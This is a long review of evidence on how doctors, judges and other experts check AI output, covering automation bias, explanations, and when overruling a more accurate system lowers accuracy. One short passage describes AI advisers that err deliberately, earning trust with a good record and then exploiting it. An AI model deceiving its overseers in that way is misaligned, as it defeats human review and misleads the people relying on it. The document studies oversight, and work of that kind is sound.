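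Doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those who did not. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant, perhaps because they would have managed these cases well alone. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

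The hidden suggestions also show that doctors and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A doctor who would have made the same mistake as the AI is a poor check on it, even without automation bias.

Doctors also gain little from a list of suggestions that leaves out the right answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors the real records of five patients each, all with rare blood diseases. The doctors diagnosed each patient first without help, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and again after reading its reasoning. With the list, less experienced doctors and those from other specialties improved until their scores no longer differed significantly from the blood specialists' scores. The specialists, who had started much higher, did not improve significantly.

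When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse. The odds of not improving were about 46 times higher than with a good list, though the margin of error runs from 6 to nearly 6,000. Much of this effect is unavoidable, because a list without the right diagnosis is unlikely to help doctors find it. The figure also combines doctors who kept their first answer with any who switched to a worse one, so it does not show how many the list misled.

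A larger study did count how often specialists gave up right answers. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, then showed them advice that was sometimes wrong and let them reconsider. In 569 cases, a dermatologist was right at first and the advice was wrong. The dermatologists kept their answer in 487 of these cases (85.6%) and abandoned it in the other 14.4%.

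These dermatologists resisted wrong advice much better than Dratsch's radiologists, but mainly because they rarely changed their minds. In the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they adopted it only 10% of the time, so they were no more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one. On a separate measure of reliance, they followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice, but their accuracy rose by only one point. People who ignore most advice will resist most bad advice even if they can't tell it from good advice.

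### How much seniority protects

The table compares the least and most experienced readers in three experiments. In the second, from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half of the estimates each trainee saw were deliberately wrong, typically by 41 percentage points. In the third, from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI that sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

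| Experiment | What the readers got right | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammogram category, with right and then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Next step for the patient, with right and then wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

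Experience helped in all three experiments, but the benefit varied widely. Dratsch's radiologists with more than 15 years' experience lost 37 points, while trainees in their fourth and fifth years lost about one. The trainees could probably check the AI's answer more easily, because they read a report that already described the findings, and the false estimate was usually far from what that report implied. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the image themselves and choose one exact category. Ease of checking may therefore matter as much as seniority. All three experiments are small, and each aneurysm percentage comes from only 30 readings.

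Knowledge of the particular subject may also matter more than years in the job. The senior trainees had all completed a placement in breast imaging, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that placement from that of general experience.

The senior trainees rated their trust in the AI's estimates on a five-point scale, with a median of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. Unlike most of the dermatologists, they could tell good advice from bad. The junior trainees' median fell only from 4 to 3, so they had some doubt about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found the same pattern in a small study of mostly nurses, who trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of them.

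### Whether explanations expose errors

An AI system's reasons might help an expert find the faulty step, or they might make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three ways of presenting a diagnosis. Each of 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, diagnosed 20 published cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

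| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | Gain over radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25% to 31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 63% to 80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. This is true compared with seeing the list, which may have led radiologists to assume that one of the five diagnoses had to be right. However, radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The clearer difference was that they were more likely to accept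 right ones.

The comparison also has weaknesses. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists who read that reasoning had better advice to follow. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning gave no significant advantage. The radiologists who read it also saw only four wrong diagnoses each, so the 30% figure depends heavily on those few cases.

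Yu and colleagues found no benefit from showing reasoning. Doctors who had seen a list without the right diagnosis did no better after reading o1's reasoning, and the whole group did not improve significantly between the second answer and the third. Visual explanations have also added little. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced its prediction. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

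A written argument may still help when the reader knows how to check its faulty step. None of these studies measured how often doctors found the faulty step, so nobody knows whether those who rejected a wrong diagnosis had seen the mistake in the reasoning or preferred their own answer.

### Warnings and training

All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still misled many of them. The course may have made them less likely to be misled, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

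General warnings about an AI system's errors don't identify which answers are wrong, and they have not reliably stopped reviewers from accepting those answers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, raters missed more than half of the planted errors despite a warning to verify the scores.

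According to the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its answers, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these. Showing probabilities would help most if the system were less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

Another proposal is to make doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, recommend a form of supervision in which trainees must state their own reasoning first. Küper's dermatologists answered before they saw the advice, and most of them kept their right answers. But they also kept their wrong ones, and the study had no group that saw the advice first. Recording a first answer would at least let the hospital count how many right answers doctors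 changed after seeing the AI's.

Better evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned specialists to training or no training and then gave both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. The researchers would need to report how often each group rejected right advice, because training that only made doctors more suspicious would also lead them to accept fewer wrong answers.

### From experiments to hospitals

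Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Dratsch's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, and Qazi's altered advice was wrong half of the time. Few hospitals would install software that inaccurate. If Dratsch's very experienced radiologists used a system that was wrong 5% of the time, and followed right and wrong suggestions as often as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 71% at a 30% error rate. But they would still miss about the same share of the wrong suggestions. They might even catch a smaller share, since people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

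Doctors in an experiment also cannot harm a patient, so they may put less effort into checking. Participants usually could not consult a colleague, order another test or see the patient again. European breast screening often uses two readers, but a second reader who sees the same wrong suggestion may make the same mistake.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed two-thirds of the patients before their appointments and wrote the specialist a report that included possible diagnoses. The researchers then trained a program to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had a chatbot report. It did little better than guessing, so they found no sign that specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments.

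The trial doesn't show that the specialists would have caught a wrong report, because the researchers planted no errors and did not measure what specialists did when the chatbot was mistaken. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds per report, and most of those who found the system useful said its suggested diagnoses were among its best features. The reports agreed with the specialists' own diagnoses in two-thirds of cases and disagreed in only a few per cent. Many of the remaining notes were blank, so they revealed little about the specialists' reasoning.

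*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which software misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians could look at the tracings themselves, but they accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs such as blood thinners.

### When the doctor cannot check the answer

In most of these experiments, the doctors were competent to find the right answer themselves. A radiologist can grade a mammogram without help, and the information needed to reject the wrong suggestion was on the screen. Specialists therefore sometimes miss errors they could have caught. They would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in arguments they lack the competence to check.

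In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI system. When the advice was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with its diagnosis. Those who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. The 10% figure isn't directly comparable with the one for Küper's dermatologists, which covers only cases they had first got right, but it fits the idea that resisting wrong advice depends on knowing the subject. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

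In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested doctors on a made-up disease, which they could know nothing about. Across two online experiments, 223 doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

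In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The doctors treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the rest. An earlier study of ordinary internet users by the same researchers found the same pattern, so medical training seems to have given little protection.

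Following the labels also kept doctors from seeing evidence against them. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recover without the drug. Treating half of each group, regardless of label, would have left 15 untreated patients in each for comparison. The same can happen in a hospital that acts on nearly every recommendation from an AI system, because it rarely learns what would have happened otherwise.

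Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to follow the system. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Many doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The ratings are harder to excuse, because the doctors had seen 60 outcomes by then.

These experiments also required an answer in every case, whereas a referee or safety assessor can decline to judge. Declining helps only if reviewers recognise when they should, and the internists in Meyer's study lost very little confidence when their cases became much harder. Reviewers who do recognise it must still rely on something other than their own reading of the argument, such as the system's track record, and then decide when to overrule a system that is usually right.

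## When overruling a more accurate AI system lowers accuracy

An expert who overrules an AI system may correct a mistake or introduce one. Some researchers therefore argue that once a system is more accurate than its reviewers, they should accept its answers except in rare and obvious cases. This argument was first made about simple formulas, before modern AI.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would reoffend. A clinician could weigh the information and make a judgement, or a clerk could put the same kind of information into a fixed formula. In all but one of the roughly 20 comparative studies Meehl found, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

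In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview with the person.

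Defenders of formulas attribute this to consistency. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer varies with mood, fatigue and the last case they saw. Meehl accepted that a person sometimes knows a decisive fact. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

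In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might beat the formula by overriding it less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

Suppose an AI system answers *N* cases and gets a share *a* of them right. Experts then override some answers, correcting *c* wrong ones and spoiling *s* right ones. The final accuracy is

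*a* + (*c* − *s*) / *N*

Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if they correct more answers than they spoil. Overrides that replace one wrong answer with another change nothing.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, an AI gets 900 right and experts override 150 of its answers. Fifty of these overrides correct an error, 80 replace a right answer with a wrong one, and 20 replace one wrong answer with another. That leaves 870 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

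These experts are good reviewers by the usual measures. They reject 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 80 of the 900 right ones, a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. The raters in Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos did considerably worse. The experts still lower accuracy, because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so they reject more right answers than wrong ones. They also supply the right answer in only 50 of the 70 cases where they reject a wrong one.

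The table shows what happens if the AI improves while the experts still override 150 of every 1,000 answers, reject 70% of its wrong answers, and correct the same proportion of those.

| AI alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 10 | 89.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 80 | 87.0% |
| 95% | 25 | 115 | 86.0% |
| 99% | 5 | 143 | 85.2% |

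The final accuracy falls as the AI improves, because it makes fewer errors, so more of the 150 overrides reject right answers. Real experts would probably override a better system less often, but if they still rejected 9% of its right answers, the final accuracy with a 99% accurate system would be only 90.7%.

### What happens when people use a better system

Few studies count how many answers people correct and how many they spoil when they overrule AI, but many compare the accuracy of people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

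The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so when a combination performed worse than the AI alone, people's changes did more harm than good.

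One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both outcomes with the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Participants in the pooled studies ranged from doctors to crowd workers, but neither the type of participant nor showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made a significant difference. The AI systems studied are old, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, the finding that matters for today's systems is the loss when the AI is more accurate than the person.

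Berger, Burton and colleagues reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experimental conditions with feedback on whether participants' answers were right. When participants received both the AI's explanations and feedback, people working with the AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. No study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, referees would benefit little, since they rarely learn whether they were right.

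In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave fifty American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had used it marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

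The doctors may have rejected good suggestions, but they may also have received worse answers, because they wrote their own questions, whereas the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, including poor prompting and a reluctance to abandon first impressions. The trial therefore shows that access to a more accurate system did not make the doctors nearly as accurate as the system, but it does not show how many of the system's right answers they overruled.

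AI's lead over doctors has since grown. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors to decide what to ask a patient and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

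The doctors in the study worked without the system, so there were no overrides to count, but their scores and the AI's can be used to estimate how selective a doctor would have to be when overruling it. If doctors are as likely to be right on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, then in 100 hard cases a doctor would be right and the AI wrong in about 6, and the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53. The doctor would have to overrule the AI in the 6 cases and defer in nearly all of the 53, without knowing which were which. If the AI's errors fall on the hardest cases, there would be fewer than 6 cases where the doctor could correct it.

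The cases were simulated. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains that a program answered each question from the patient's record and made up a realistic test result if the record had none. The physicians were generalists working alone, so teams of specialists might have narrowed the gap. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the tool on patients in emergency waiting rooms.

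### Judges who overrule a risk score

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In many courts, a statistical tool predicts whether each defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, and recommends release or detention. Judges often disagree with the recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study in which judges followed such recommendations 70% of the time.

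The effect of judges' overrides is hard to measure because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses the fact that a large American city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so judges saw similar defendants but some released more of them. The paper uses the outcomes for defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate what similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

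They then compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% the score rated least risky. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who overrides the score only to release more people will do no worse than the score would when releasing the same number.

Judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the score, but *Man and machine* gives the number of judges as 62, so this group was only about six people.

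The successful judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, and overrode the score about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups had private information about defendants, but only the successful judges used it well. In a survey, those judges said they gave weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, which the score left out. Less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

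A judge might also override a score because its recommendations are too strict. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges such a score, and suggests that its recommendations may be harsher than necessary. Angelova and colleagues' comparison allows for this because it evaluates how the score ranks defendants, not the cutoff it uses to recommend release. A judge could therefore be right to release more people than the score recommends and still choose the wrong people to release.

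### Radiologists who misuse good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when radiologists use an AI system that is usually more accurate than they are. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. For some cases the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities for each disease, for some the patient's clinical history, and for some both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

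The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions raised their accuracy when the AI was highly confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists could use information the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. The second is that the radiologists treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

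Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and judges that it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's evidence for the disease includes the same shadow. If the shadow is its only evidence, the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and ends up 64% sure.

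Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only give an AI's predictions too little weight still gain from seeing them, while people who count the same evidence twice can do worse than if they had never seen them. The radiologists they studied tended to give the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect, whereas radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions. Radiologists can use an AI's advice too little overall and still accept it in particular cases where they should not.

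### When experts are right to overrule

The strongest field evidence that experts can pick out a system's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

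The workers could consult the records behind a score, so a faulty score could conflict with what they had read. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg example. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also gives data errors and unusual facts about a case as reasons to let judges override a score. The study of the workers compared faulty scores with the ones the tool should have produced, so it does not show that the workers would have improved on the tool when it worked properly.

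Accuracy also counts every error equally. In the example with 50 corrected and 80 spoiled answers, the overrides do more good than harm if the average error they fix is more than 1.6 times as serious as the average error they introduce. If the 50 include several missed heart attacks and the 80 mostly lead to unnecessary blood tests, a hospital should accept the fall from 90% to 87%. Overrides can also do more harm than the fall in accuracy indicates, when experts spoil answers that mattered.

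Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that a system's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular patient, because AI is reliable on common conditions and fails on rare, atypical ones. Microsoft's results count against this as a general claim, since its system's lead over physicians was larger on the unusual cases (47 points) than on the typical ones (33 points). The argument is stronger when a system is used on patients unlike those in its training data. Toma and Yusupov cite software for reading wrist X-rays that raised many false alarms on children, whose growing bones look different. A radiologist who knows that nobody has tested the software on children has good reason to distrust its answers for any child, even if it is accurate in adults.

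A system that errs deliberately is a different case, because it can earn trust with a good record and then exploit it, as some advisers did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. The power to override protects against this only if the expert can recognise the error. When the argument exceeds the expert's competence, it would be safer to limit what the system can do without other checks.

There are also reasons unrelated to accuracy for keeping the power to override. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing on the understanding that judges keep their discretion. A defendant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision. This is a reason to give judges the power to override, but it does not determine how often they should use it.

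### A rule for overriding

For a question with two possible answers, probability theory gives a simple rule. If a system is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. An expert who notices something wrong should override only if they would notice it more than nine times as often when the system is wrong as when it is right. In general, the ratio must exceed

*a* / (1 − *a*)

When a question has two possible answers, overruling an AI that is 90% accurate raises accuracy only if experts reject its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones. For an AI that is 99% accurate, the ratio must exceed 99. The experts in the example with 150 overrides had a ratio of about eight, short of the nine they needed. With more than two possible answers the threshold is higher, because the expert's replacement may also be wrong. If wrongly overruling the AI and wrongly accepting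 its answer are not equally harmful, an institution can raise or lower the threshold accordingly. A broken leg is strong enough evidence to overrule a prediction that a professor will be at the cinema, because a professor with a broken leg will almost never be there.

Few experts can estimate such a ratio, so researchers have looked for rules that are easier to apply. Recchia and colleagues found signs of one when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which lay people answered difficult questions with an AI model's help. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of people's success came from giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That rule works only while people know things the model does not, and the researchers expect this advantage to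 shrink as models improve. It also requires people to recognise when they know the answer, and experts' confidence is an unreliable guide to that.

Encouraging people to doubt the AI does not tell them when to overrule it. In another of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, 192 online participants questioned a model that was right 75% of the time. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but had no overall advantage.

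Another approach avoids overrides by dividing the cases in advance. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Agarwal and colleagues, who include Rajpurkar, used their experimental data to calculate the best division based on the AI's prediction for each case. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Radiologists with AI assistance would be the best choice for many more cases if they correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information.

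A study published in August 2026 tested a selective rule, which divides cases between radiologists and an AI, but the researchers calculated the result afterwards from the radiologists' readings and did not run a clinic that way. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and a stronger system would probably leave radiologists fewer cases. Similar rules have had mixed results with lay people. Sending an AI's least confident answers to human raters helped a little in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but it made almost no difference in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which covered a wider range of tasks.

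Angelova and colleagues' results suggest a third rule, which is to let people override only if their past overrides have improved accuracy. Seniority would be a poor substitute, since the judges who did this had no more experience than the others. The study did not test this rule, which would need a lot of data. Suppose an expert's overrides correct 50 answers for every 80 they make wrong. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that expert from one who breaks even, an institution would need to learn the true answer in about 145 cases where the override changed whether the answer was right. A busy radiologist might reach that number in a year or two if the hospital followed up the patients, but a referee who reviews ten papers a year never would.

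## Arguments that span more fields than any one expert knows

An expert with a good record of overruling an AI system earned that record in one field, but many AI-written arguments cover several. Such an argument can exceed every reviewer's competence even if each step would be routine for some specialist. Extra time does not solve this, because a toxicologist cannot become a hydrologist in a month.

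Suppose an AI system reports that a town's water is safe to drink after a chemical spill. An engineer can check how much of the chemical escaped, a hydrologist how much reached the reservoir, a chemist how much the treatment plant removes, an epidemiologist how much people drink, and a toxicologist how much is harmful. According to the report, residents will take in an average of 4 micrograms a day over the year, and up to 20 micrograms on any one day is harmless. Both figures may be right, but residents would also average 4 micrograms a day if they took in 104 a day for two weeks and none for the rest of the year. The report's mistake is to treat a yearly average as a daily maximum. The town can hire an expert to check each part of the report and still have nobody responsible for checking whether one specialist's figure can be compared with another's.

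### Knowledge that no single person holds

People relied on such arguments long before AI. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often high-energy light produces a rare particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 relevant events. William Bugg, a co-author, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Hardwig adds that many authors of such a paper will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

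Hardwig illustrates the situation with five people. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C learns *m* from A and knows that if *m* is true, so is *o*. D learns *n* from B and *o* from C, and knows that if both are true, so is *p*. E learns *p* from D. If nobody has checked the whole argument, either D and E know *p* without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows *p*, and Hardwig leaves the reader to choose.

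D's step joins the other experts' findings, and the example assumes that D gets it right. In the water report, D would have to notice that the epidemiologist's and toxicologist's figures measure different things. In another article, published in 1991, Hardwig argued that relying on colleagues also means relying on their honesty, their competence and their sense of what they do not know. Experts' confidence is an unreliable guide to how well they recognize the limits of their knowledge.

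Mathematicians, too, use published results without checking the details of the proofs, as *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* discusses. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) notes that they often have to form a belief about a theorem whose proof they cannot consult.

Bugg's team had one safeguard that an AI-written report may lack. A few people drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue about how they had analysed the data, so specialists could question the links between fields before a referee saw the paper. No such meeting takes place when one AI system writes the whole report. But a system that has learned from the literature of all five fields might notice a mismatch that five specialists would miss, so it could make either fewer or more errors in those links than a human team.

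### Experts outside their own field

A reviewer of the water report who approves all of it has to judge matters outside their own training. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls this trespassing. An obvious example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Less obvious cases arise from what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

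Experts who pass judgment outside their field might defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne argues that they rarely have good reason to believe any of these, and he expects the claim about skills to be among the most common. Psychologists have found that people often fail to apply a skill outside the setting where they learned it, or apply it where it doesn't belong. In one study, about three-quarters of schoolchildren gave a number when told that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was.

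Experts' skills sometimes carry over to subjects outside their specialty. When historians and high school students interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution, specialists in American history did better than other historians, but the historians as a group did better than the students.

Ballantyne advises experts either to learn the other field or to give confident answers only to questions within their own. One way to do the latter is to make a claim conditional. The toxicologist could sign a statement that the water is harmless if nobody takes in more than 20 micrograms on any day, and the epidemiologist could sign one that average intake is 4 micrograms a day. Both statements would be true, but together they would not show that the water is safe. With both in writing, a reader without any toxicology could see that one is about a maximum and the other about an average.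 Other links between fields can be checked only by someone who knows both. For example, judging whether a developer's test questions resemble what an attacker would ask takes someone who understands both testing and attacks.

Ballantyne also suggests that experts never trespass alone, and that they try out their answers on a colleague from the other field. But they may be unable to tell whether that colleague represents the field well. Levy and Varley think in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer.

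*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* argues that expertise in one field can make people worse than novices in another. It defines transitive expert error as applying reasoning that is valid in one field to another that looks similar but works differently. Experts give too much weight to resemblances such as shared vocabulary, and they stay confident because the problem looks familiar. Epidemiologists and financial analysts both talk about "transmission", for example, but they mean different processes. The paper predicts the most errors when two fields share vocabulary, when people want an immediate answer, and when feedback comes late.

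The evidence for this is thin, and by its own account the paper presents no new empirical results. Its main case is the 2008 financial crisis, before which physicists and mathematicians had built models for pricing financial products. Unlike the particles in a physicist's model, traders react to the model. The case does not compare these modellers with novices or economists working on the same problem, so it cannot show that their expertise made them worse. The paper also claims that experts feel no less sure outside their field, but the 1999 study it cites tested how well experts predict novices' performance. The historians' results also count against a general version of the claim, although periods of history have more in common than vocabulary.

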